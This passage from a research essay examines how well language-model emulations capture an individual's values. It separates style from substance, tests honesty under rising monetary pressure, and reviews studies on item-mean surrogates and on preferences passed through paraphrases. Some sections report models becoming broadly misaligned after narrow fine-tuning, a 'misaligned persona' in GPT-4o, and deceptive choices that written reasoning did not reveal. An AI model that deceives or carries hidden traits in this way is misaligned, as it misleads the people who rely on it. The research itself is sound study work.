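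A simpler explanation is that the interviews contained hardly anything relevant. In the subset of 200, no transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. If this explanation is right, asking the right questions might have fixed the problem. But if Park and colleagues are right about incentives, even a direct question would not be enough, because what people said they would do with the money might differ from what they did. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Which one is right determines whether the builder of the scientist's emulation can use her statements about integrity as evidence or needs records of her past decisions.

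### Answers that fit almost anyone

Many other studies of individual emulations, often called digital twins, use Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The last of four rounds repeated 88 earlier questions, so participants' answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original emulations reached 71.7% average accuracy, or about 87.7% of the participants' own retest accuracy.

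When Peng and colleagues invited people from the same pool to their 19 new studies, emulations given the full record were barely more accurate than emulations given no personal data. The correlation between people and their emulations was positive on 157 of 164 outcomes but averaged only 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also estimate that the emulations' average answer predicted the human average about as well as asking ten people would.

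Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how an emulation can be accurate while barely distinguishing one person from another. If most people give similar answers to a question, a prediction near the average human answer (the "item mean") will be close to nearly everyone's answer. They reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six checked whether the model did better than the item mean.

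### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

The item mean is the same for everybody. The person signal is how far above or below average someone's answers tend to be across all questions. The person-by-item signal is how far their answer to a particular question consistently differs from what the item mean and that general tendency would predict. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

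Suppose the scientist rates her agreement with three statements from 0 to 100. She tends to agree with things a little less than other people do, so her person signal is −10.

| Statement | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to funders should include failed experiments | 80 | −10 | +20 | +5 | 95 |
| A funder may see a positive result before anyone has repeated it | 60 | −10 | −25 | −5 | 20 |
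| Referees should sign their reviews | 50 | −10 | +5 | +5 | 50 |

A month later the noise might be −5, +5 and −5, and her answers would be 85, 30 and 40. The −25, which reflects her rule about unrepeated results, appears both times.

An emulation built without any information about her that answered 80, 60 and 50 would miss her first answers by 15, 40 and 0 points. Its average error would be about 18 points, so its accuracy on Peng and colleagues' measure would be 0.82, even though it would not reflect her rule at all.

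To detect this, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the emulation's answer and correlate what is left. If z is the person's answer, ẑ the emulation's answer and z̄ the item mean, their score is

R² = Corr(z − z̄, ẑ − z̄)²,

pooled over all people and questions. It measures how much of the variation in people's departures from the average the emulation can account for. Answering with the item mean earns nothing, because ẑ − z̄ is then always zero. They applied the score to four public datasets, along with a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average of other people's answers:

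| Dataset | Emulations' accuracy | Item-mean baseline | R² for departures from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four, a predictor that ignored the person was more accurate than the emulations. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the language models, which were not given other people's answers to the questions. Still, the result means that 70% or 75% accuracy on such questions is not evidence that an emulation has captured an individual.

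### The 61.2% ceiling

Low scores would not matter if people's departures from the average were mostly noise. To check this, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500 that participants had answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of departures was 0.612.

This number is a ceiling on how much of the variation an emulation can account for. We can write a departure as S + N, where S is the stable part and N is independent noise. The noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, so the two answers share only S, and their correlation is Var(S)/(Var(S) + Var(N)). A perfect emulation would predict S exactly, and the squared correlation between S and S + N is the same fraction. Even a perfect emulation would therefore account for only 61.2% of the variation, because the other 38.8% is noise.

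The emulations accounted for 5.3 points out of a possible 61.2, or about 9%. Most of what they missed was stable.

The stable part consists mainly of reactions to particular questions. Of the 61.2 points, the person signal makes up 6.4 and the person-by-item signal 54.8. The emulations recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the emulations never saw, recovered 58% of it. (An earlier answer contains noise too, so it can't recover everything. The variance estimates imply a figure of about 59%.)

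Recovery also depended heavily on the topic. On ten questions about which policies participants supported, the emulations recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal, roughly a quarter of the total. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered 0.4 points, although people's answers were nearly as stable. A record of someone's politics evidently helps a model predict her opinion of a policy but does little to help it predict her response to an unrelated problem.

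The records contained more information than the language model extracted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records and trained it on other participants' answers to each question. It accounted for 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, almost three times as much as the emulations. The emulations didn't have other participants' answers, so the result doesn't show that better prompting would close the gap.

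### Reshuffling the predictions

A score as small as 4.4% might be an artifact of the method. To check, Ahn and colleagues reassigned the emulations' predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants in the same study and left the human answers in place. This reshuffling preserves the average and spread of the predictions and removes only the match between person and emulation. In 10,000 reshuffles, the score never rose above 0.036%, so the emulations had learned something about their source people, though not much.

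Reassigning predictions at random also separates them from the person's age, education and party, so the check does not rule out stereotypes. Emulations given only demographic facts scored 2.2%, about half their score with the full record. A stricter check would swap predictions only between people with the same demographics. The scientist, for example, would get the predictions made for another careful scientist of her age and field, to see whether they matched her less well.

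### Fine-tuning on people's answers

In two datasets, fine-tuning made the emulations worse at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, this widened the spread of the emulations' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the added variation didn't match the differences between individual participants. The person-by-item signal that the emulations recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model cut this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5.

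Park and colleagues got the opposite result. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews and survey answers raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude's 72.8%. Their result differed because they trained the model on other participants' answers to the test questions. Ahn and colleagues found the same dependence on training data in a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. The model accounted for 7.6% of the variation in those studies but 0.7% in 40 others, where a model without that fine-tuning accounted for 1.8%.

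On the money games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model reduced the average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A tester who looked only at the average error would mistake this for progress.

Gwern proposes training a model on one person's letters and chats. None of these experiments did that, so they do not refute his plan, but they suggest that gains on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. The funder's letter is a new question in this sense, because nobody has a thousand other scientists' replies to it to train a model on.

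### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues studied emulations of the same people, but Toubia and colleagues reported accuracy, while Peng and colleagues also reported correlations across people. Predictions close to the average answer to each question can produce high accuracy but not high correlations. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of retest accuracy on Twin-2K-500, while the emulations reached 89.0%.

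A correlation can also mislead if it is calculated across questions instead of across people. A prediction that the scientist will agree more with reporting failures than with signing reviews is probably right, but it would be right for most scientists. In Peng and colleagues' studies, other people's average answers correlated 0.415 with a typical participant's answers across questions, while the participant's own emulation correlated 0.350. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran several newer models on Twin-2K-500 and found the same difference between the two kinds of correlation. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half the tasks.

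The results also depend on the type of question. In Park and colleagues' data, with the same model and the same people, emulations built from interviews had a correlation across people of 0.11 in the games but 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers. (The survey figure is an estimate for the attitude behind the answer options, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation.) Those emulations also did ten points better than guessing the most common answer, unlike the emulations in Ahn and colleagues' datasets. Attitudes to religion, family and politics are correlated, so knowing some of them helps a model predict the rest.

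Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, obtained similarly high figures from a long-running German household survey covering subjects such as work, family and consumption. They built emulations of 500 people and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the same survey. The best set-ups reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation across people of 0.590. Peng and colleagues instead asked about new situations, such as whether to share a particular article. Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500, note that many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the information about the participants. Their emulations could reproduce an average effect while giving little indication of which people departed from it.

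Switching to a newer model improved accuracy less than adding richer data about the person did. Park and colleagues first ran their study with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When they moved to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.8% with the richest data and from 56.2% to 60.4% with demographic facts. The newer model was better at predicting people in general, but the benefit of knowing the individual stayed at about 12 points. In the games, the error of the interview-based emulations did not change.

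### Commitments under pressure

Almost none of these questions test whether a person keeps a commitment when doing so means giving something up. A participant who tells a survey that honesty matters loses nothing by saying so, and an emulation that predicts the answer has predicted only what the participant says. In the money games, generosity does cost participants money, but only a few dollars, and they had made no prior commitment to give. The games also had no matched control in which the same choice was free, so if an emulation and its source person both gave away $2, a tester could not tell whether either would have given more when giving cost nothing.

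Park and colleagues' study included five published experiments with treatment and control versions. In most of them, each participant saw only one version, and saw the same one again two weeks later, so the data show how the average person responded to the change but not how any particular person did. The emulations responded too strongly. The typical effect was 4.9 times as large as among the participants when the emulations were given the richest data, and 8.2 times as large when they were given demographic facts. Over a third of the excess in the first case arose because the emulations' answers varied too little within each version. A tester might likewise find that the promise of renewal has a large effect on the scientist's emulation when it would hardly affect the scientist herself.

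A direct test would have the scientist answer both the pressured letter and its control, on two occasions, and compare the change in her choices with the change in the emulation's. Such changes are harder to measure than single answers. Suppose the variance in each of her answers is 61.2% stable and 38.8% noise, as in Twin-2K-500, and the stable parts of her answers to the two letters correlate at 0.8. The difference between her answers then has a stable variance of 2 × 61.2 × (1 − 0.8), or about 24.5, and a noise variance of 2 × 38.8, or 77.6. This lowers the ceiling from 61.2% to about 24%. Averaging over ten comparable pairs of letters would raise it to about 76%, if the pairs measured the same tendency and she did not begin to recognise them.

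## Varying style and values separately

In the scientist's letters, her style and her choices always occur together. The letters in which she holds back unrepeated results also have her short paragraphs and dry remarks. An emulation built from them could have learned the style, the choices or both, and its replies to familiar requests would look much the same in each case. A tester can find out which it learned by making archives that change either the style or the choices and keep the other the same.

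### Four archives

The comparison needs another person, such as the second scientist, who believes in telling funders about positive results at once. Suppose this colleague writes long, warm letters. Crossing the two styles with the two sets of choices gives four archives:

| | Scientist's choices | Colleague's choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientist's style** | Short, dry letters that hold back unrepeated results | Short, dry letters that send results at once |
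| **Colleague's style** | Long, warm letters that hold back unrepeated results | Long, warm letters that send results at once |

The two people have already written the archives in which style and choices match. The tester has to make the other two.

The tester then builds an emulation from each archive, using the same underlying model and method, and gives all four the same new requests. The tester scores each reply separately for whether the emulation held the result back and for how much the wording resembles the scientist's. Whoever scores the decision should see only a one-line summary of it, so that the wording can't influence the score.

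Suppose the emulations hold back a new unrepeated result in these shares of runs:

| | Scientist's choices | Colleague's choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientist's style** | 90% | 40% |
| **Colleague's style** | 80% | 30% |

Replacing the colleague's choices with the scientist's raises the rate by 50 points in either style, and replacing the colleague's style with hers raises it by 10 points with either set of choices. A tester who had only the two natural archives would see a 60-point gap between the emulations and might credit all of it to her recorded choices.

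With 20 runs per emulation, the margin of error on each effect is about 18 points, so the 10-point effect of style could easily be chance. With 200 runs, the margin falls to about 6 points. It covers only variation between runs of one request, so the tester would need several different requests to draw any conclusion about her rule in general.

If the emulations held the result back whenever the archive was in her style, regardless of whose choices it contained, the model would be guessing a person's choices from the way she writes. If all four emulations behaved alike, the likely cause would be the underlying model's default values, though the archives might also be too small to have any effect. The pattern would be hardest to interpret if only her unaltered archive, with both her style and her choices, produced her behaviour. Her wording may help the model connect her decisions, or the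 rewriting may have damaged the record of them.

### Crossing the test instead

An easier version leaves the archive unchanged and re-pairs values with surface features only in the test options. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models examples of an invented user choosing between AI tools. The user always preferred the same value paired with the same surface feature, for example avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

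The models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the number of examples to 40 made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the figure to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it to 33%. The options were clear enough that human checkers who knew the two combinations could tell which option was which in 98% of 210 trials.

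For the scientist, the tester would show the model her real letters and then two drafts of a letter to a funder. The first is short and dry, like her own letters, but includes a result that has not been repeated. The second is long and warm and leaves that result out. If the model predicts that she would send the first, it has learned more from her manner than from her rule against sharing unrepeated results.

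However, the examples support both predictions equally well, so the 30% is not an error rate. A user whose choices always combine formality with harm avoidance may simply like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and they describe the perfect correlation between values and surface features in their examples as a worst case. Their result shows which of the two patterns the models pick up more readily. The models date from 2025 or earlier and received the examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Some of the surface features, such as whether a tool adapts to its user, were unrelated to writing. If the source is a real person, the tester can also ask her which draft she would send.

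### Making the crossed archives

One way to make a letter for a crossed archive is to summarize the original's content, then have a language model write a new letter from the summary and samples of the other person's prose. *Catch Me If You Can?* tests imitation this way and notes that models often default to a generic style. Another way is to rewrite the letter directly. *HyperStyler* (2026) had annotators judge, for several rewriting systems, whether the rewrite or the source text was closer to the target author's style. They chose the rewrite 61% of the time for HyperStyler and 47% of the time for GPT-5.4. If the builder didn't check the rewrites, many letters in the crossed archives would still sound like their original authors.

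The check therefore has to cover both style and meaning, and it helps to ask about each separately. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), annotators first judged which of two rewrites was closer in style to a sample of the target author's writing, then which was closer in meaning to the original text. For both questions, they could also answer "tie" or "neither".

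One clause can reverse the decision in a letter, so asking whether a rewrite has the "same meaning" is too vague. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how language models judge research ideas, had two annotators check 320 pairs of originals and rewrites for changes to the research question, mechanism, variables, constraints, methodology and contribution. The annotators also judged whether the remaining differences were mainly stylistic. For the scientist's letters, the list might include what the funder asked for, what she sent, what she withheld, her reason, and what, if anything, would change her mind. Readers who have not seen the original could fill in this list from the rewrite, and the tester would discard any letter for which their answers differed from the original.

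Automatic measures can screen a large archive, but many score how similar two texts are, and a successful change of style makes texts less similar. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) compared eight measures in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* and concluded that a measure of preserved content has to account for the intended change of style.

Some features of writing reflect both style and values. "I would rather not send this yet" and "I won't send this" differ in tone and in how firmly the writer has decided. The tester has to choose in advance whether to count firmness as style. If it counts, the crossed archives will vary the strength of the writer's commitment along with the wording, and part of any apparent effect of style will come from the difference in commitment.

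### What a faithful paraphrase can still pass on

A rewrite may change what an emulation learns even if it passes every check that the meaning is the same. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrase that a judging model scored at 0.95 or lower for faithfulness, and any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

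The copy trained on paraphrases from a model instructed to love dolphins named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The gap was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant. The preference carried over even when the paraphrased sentences insulted the animal (18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles).

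Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, used the same model as writer and learner, and had no human annotators confirm that the paraphrases were faithful. Still, their experiment shows how a two-by-two design could go wrong. If a language model rewrote the two crossed archives but the people's own letters were left unchanged, a difference between the emulations might come from the rewriting model. To avoid this, researchers can put all four archives through the same rewriter, including those that keep their original style, and give the rewriter no description of either person's values. Using a rewriter from a different model family than the emulation's underlying model adds some protection, since the evidence that this kind of transmission occurs between families is mixed.

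### Evidence that style and substance can separate

The Individual Turing Test, in which seven friends judged imitations of one volunteer, provides indirect evidence that style and values can be varied separately, because fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat and retrieval helped mainly with opinions. When asked about life in big and small cities, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with only fine-tuning replied breezily that both had their appeal, while the model with both fine-tuning and retrieval chose big cities.

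Guo and colleagues inferred the split from the kind of question on which each method did well. They used 30 questions of each kind and one small underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not deliberately combine the volunteer's style with somebody else's opinion in any reply, and each friend gave each whole reply a single rank. The systems named different favourite film genres, although they all drew on the same messages. A friend's ranking therefore mixes how much each reply sounds like the volunteer with whether it gets the volunteer's tastes right.

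The friends seem to have given style considerable weight. Adding fine-tuning to a retrieval system produced the more plausible reply in 69% of head-to-head comparisons, and adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model did so in 61%.

Style can be as hard to copy as content. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on social media posts, private chats and characters from novels, and labelled each item with the abilities it required. Three abilities concerned content (opinions, memory and reasoning) and three concerned expression (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). The models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory, so both groups included easier and harder abilities. But a single item could require several abilities, and the study did not vary one while holding the others fixed. Its scores therefore can't show whether a model that copied someone's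 tone had also acquired her opinions.

A cross-imitation experiment varied the writing directly, with AI models in place of people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests while imitating one of the others, given either its name or three anonymous samples of its answers. The experimenters removed any mention of who had written the answers, then fine-tuned three other models (the students) on them, for a total of 36 fine-tunes. A classifier that identified the author of ordinary answers 82% of the time then scored the students' writing on 100 neutral requests.

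Compared with students trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers, these students' writing moved 10.6 points towards the imitated model. When the experimenters asked the students which model they were, their claims moved only 0.3 points towards it (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). They still claimed to be the teacher 17.7 points more often than students trained on human text did.

A claimed identity is the name a model gives when someone asks, not a value, and the experimenters did not measure whether it affected any choice. The result shows that training can change a model's writing without changing another trait learned from the same text. But one student, DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted its claimed identity substantially from Gemini towards Claude after training on Gemini's imitations of Claude. The experimenters also ran most of the 36 combinations only once.

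### When a change of style changes the answers

Other experiments changed only the style of the training text, and the model's opinions shifted too. In one, the experimenter took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. After fine-tuning on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

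GPT-4o-mini rated almost all the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The authoritarian answers are therefore unlikely to come from political opinions stated in the text. They could come from the style, or from hidden traces of the rewriting model like those Gisler and colleagues found. The experimenter gave each model the questionnaire ten times, which shows how much a model's answers vary but not whether repeating the training would have the same effect.

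Profanity had a milder effect. Another experimenter had a language model add swearing to factual answers on encyclopedia topics. He kept about 2,000 answers that both this model and a second one judged to be otherwise unchanged, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. An automatic judge rated many of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions as badly out of line with human values. The experimenter read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish. Most of the others were just gruff or crude, and the judge had rated them poorly even though its instructions allowed profanity. Fine-tuning on the original answers, without the swearing, had produced no malicious answers.

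So the style had changed some of the answers and misled the judge about many more. The sorting was largely one person's opinion, though relatives checked ten of the ratings. But a tester who used a language model to score an emulation of a blunt scientist could make the same mistake and count the scientist's bluntness as a lapse in values.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came closer to the full two-by-two design. They prepared left-leaning and right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, then rephrased the same answers in the conversational tone of an AI assistant. All the answers were factually defensible, and none mentioned parties or politicians. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about subjects not covered in training, such as criminal justice and the environment.

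Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers generally moved the model to the right on other subjects, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left, whatever their tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift with academic prose was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. The shifts were smaller when the answers used the assistant's tone. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, changed the answers on economics almost as much but usually had far less effect on other subjects. An emulation that works from a prompt may therefore be less prone to this spread from one subject to others.

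In their food-safety experiment, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same 100 accurate answers, written either in plain prose or in the voice of a polished wellness magazine. A language model then rated how credulous the fine-tuned models' later answers were, from 0 to 1. On health questions, training on the plain set lowered the rating by 0.05, while training on the wellness set raised it by 0.48. The model trained on the wellness set also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score on this measure fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

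Some of this may again be the judge reacting to tone, because the credulity rating also rose by 0.27 on control questions. The rewriting also went beyond style by presenting food handling as a matter of "pure vs. compromised", which a strict annotator would probably call a change of content.

### Stereotypes of a writing style

When style changes an emulation's choices, the new choices may not be the source person's. A language model learns from its training text which opinions tend to go with which ways of writing. If people who write clipped, dry letters are often strict about rules, fine-tuning on the scientist's letters might make her emulation strict too. It would then hold back an unrepeated result, as she would, but it would do the same after training on the letters of a colleague who writes in the same clipped way and sends everything immediately. The crossed archives reveal this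 problem because one of them contains that colleague's choices in her style.

Trump is a poor guide to ordinary source people in this respect. GPT-4.1's training data included a great deal about him, so tweet-like prose may elicit his own beliefs. Fine-tuning on an unknown person's letters can draw only on what the letters report and what the model has learned about people who write that way.

There is some evidence that a model can have something like a character that affects many of its answers at once. OpenAI researchers found patterns of activity in GPT-4o that correspond to a "misaligned persona". These patterns became more active in models that had started to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Strengthening the most influential pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The patterns concern harmful conduct, so they show only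 that such a character is possible.

Graham and colleagues' music experiments fit the same explanation. They fine-tuned a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, and it moved to the right on some subjects but to the left on the environment. They suggest that the model filled in the views it associated with a snobbish music professor, which don't match right-wing politics neatly.

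Some shifts follow no recognisable stereotype. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, one on liking teams from the American South and the other on liking teams from the coasts. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Across nine political questions, both copies' answers moved away from the original model's, but they were similar and had no clear partisan leaning. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, where the original model answered 9 almost every time.

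If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, that answer would have looked like a Southern stereotype. He suggests instead that training on favourite teams may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, or made them less coherent. The same control would improve the experiments on style, even though a favourite team is not a writing style. The Trump and profanity experiments each lacked a second distinctive style, so they can't show how much of the change any strong style would have caused.

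A builder might want to teach an emulation the scientist's style without the choices that the model associates with that style. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a method that might help. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and found that the rate of unsafe answers in that field predicted the rate in others. Changing the learning rate or the length of training affected both rates together. When they trained only the last few layers of the network, the models still learned the unsafe medical advice, but it spread less to other fields. This method did not reduce the spread of flattery, however, and they did not test it on writing style.

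### What friends notice

Even judges who know how the source person differs from people who write like her may fail to detect a stereotype, because they seem to attend mostly to other things. In the Personal Imitation Game, one player chats with two others and tries to identify which one is a particular friend. Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play 30 rounds with no AI involved, then interviewed the players about how they had decided and sorted the cues they mentioned into 12 kinds. Most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. Players rarely mentioned values or preferences.

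The game gave players little evidence of one another's values, because they discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train, or deal with a bomb in a museum, and nobody had to give anything up. Even without a machine, players picked the right friend in only 17 of the 30 rounds, which is statistically no better than guessing. Failing to spot an impostor in this game is therefore weak evidence of how good the impostor was.

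Of the seven friends who mistook the language-model system for the author it was imitating, five cited stylistic cues. Across the study, players often found the imitation overdone, with too many emojis and a repeated greeting. One player came closer to noticing a disposition when he called the other player incompetent, got no response, and said his real friend would have pushed back. But the lack of response may have been an effect of the prompt, which told the system to stay on topic. The study covers only one imitated person, and all 20 judges were men who had known him for two to 13 years.

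Fooling a friend is weak evidence that an emulation has the scientist's values as well as her style. Suppose an emulation with both would fool a friend in 50% of chats, and one with only her style would do so in 45%. Each fooled friend is then evidence for the first emulation over the second with a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.45, or about 1.1 to 1.

The scientist's friends could be more useful if they judged her choices without her style. The tester would put two possible decisions into the same plain wording and ask the friends which one she would make. Emulations that Park and colleagues built from bullet-point summaries of interviews predicted survey answers almost as well as those built from full transcripts, which suggests that removing her style would lose little. Before relying on the friends' answers, the tester would have to check them against decisions she has made, because many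 friends will never have seen her deal with a funder.

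## Changing what it costs to keep a commitment

The funder's letter makes a sum of money depend on a clean report. An emulation that reports the failed experiment anyway might hide it if the sum were larger. A tester can find out by raising the sum from zero in the control to $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, while keeping the rest of the letter the same. The tester runs each version many times and records how often the report includes the failed experiment.

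### The shape of the curve

Suppose three emulations report the failed experiment in these shares of runs:

| Money at stake | Firm commitment | Weighed commitment | Merely verbal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| $1,000 | 97% | 95% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 98% | 80% | 12% |
| $100,000 | 96% | 35% | 9% |
| $1 million | 97% | 10% | 8% |

A firm commitment gives a flat line because what the person would lose by keeping it doesn't affect the decision. Some people treat honesty this way. *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) describes experiments in which participants could look up what each possible report would pay them. A significant share told the truth without checking what the truth would pay.

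A commitment to honesty that is weighed against other goods gives way gradually, since enough money outweighs it. A merely verbal commitment fails at the first step. An emulation with only the verbal commitment would say, if asked, that it always reports failures, and it does report them when it has nothing to lose. Something similar happens when models play characters from earlier eras. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such personas stated the false beliefs of the time but defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. Deeper character training raised this to 62% in one model and 42% in another.

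A tester who sent only the $1 million letter would see rates of 10% and 8% and could not tell the weighed commitment from the verbal one. At $1,000, the weighed commitment looks firm. The whole curve separates all three, and it also gives a price to compare with the scientist's own. The weighed emulation would keep the commitment about half the time at roughly $50,000. With more steps, the tester could fit

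P(keep | c) = σ(β(log c* − log c)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), c is the cost, c* is the cost at which the emulation keeps the commitment half the time, and β measures how abruptly it gives way. The control has to stay out of the fit, because log 0 is undefined. For the firm commitment, the data give only a lower bound on c*, so no finite ladder can show that a commitment has no price.

Responses can also reverse in extreme cases. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a game in which the highest-scoring option came with a stated penalty of pain. As the described pain grew worse, Cohere's Command R+ switched from maximising points to avoiding pain, but when the pain was "excruciating" it went back to maximising points. Someone who tested only the worst pain would have concluded that the model ignored pain. A person's response might also reverse,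 for a better reason. The scientist might bend a little for $10,000 but refuse $1 million because an offer that large looks like a bribe.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of dilemmas that is the closest existing test to the funder's ladder. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models that had to answer immediately favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and the probability they gave it tended to fall as the cost rose. Reasoning before answering made them more honest. Yuan and colleagues cite research finding that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. An emulation that reasons before it replies could therefore give up a larger raise to stay honest than its source person would.

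The emulation's written reasoning would be a poor guide to when it will break a commitment. When Yuan and colleagues cut off one model's reasoning just before the decision, another model could use what remained to predict the honest decisions with about 97% accuracy but the deceptive ones with only about 53%, which is close to guessing.

Two curves can also share a c* but differ in steepness. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, and varied the sure number. As the sure number rises, people shift gradually from gambling to taking the sure amount. Most of the frontier models switched all at once, from nearly always gambling to nearly always taking the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly choose whichever option they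 calculate pays more on average. If the scientist would waver anywhere between $10,000 and $100,000 but her emulation flips at exactly $50,000, the emulation probably doesn't decide the way she does, even though its average price is right.

### Checking that the steps work as steps

All this assumes that the model's choices follow the order of the ladder. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested that assumption for preferences in general. They took outcome descriptions from an earlier study of model preferences and identified the property that made each outcome worth choosing. A language model wrote three versions of each description with less of that property and three with more, which, with the original, made a seven-step ladder.

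Ajayi and colleagues first checked the ladders with a judge model, which compared every pair of steps, argued for and against each step being a clean improvement, and ranked all seven steps from a shuffled list. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. They then had each of 16 model configurations make 20 forced choices between every step and each of 30 fixed statements from other ladders' subject areas, half in each order. This produced 3,000 seven-point curves per configuration. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B, so a curve passed only if the share of choices going to the ladder never fell from one step to the next.

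On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but they did not always keep to that order when weighing each step against something else. Most failures were local dips in a rising curve. The closest never-falling curve explained 93% of the variation on average, and 77.2% of the curves had a statistically reliable trend.

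Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model beat the largest. Reasoning raised the smallest model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2% and also helped the other two, but it lowered the rate for GLM-4.5, another developer's model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Pass rates were lowest on religion and personal freedom, where the training text contains deep disagreement.

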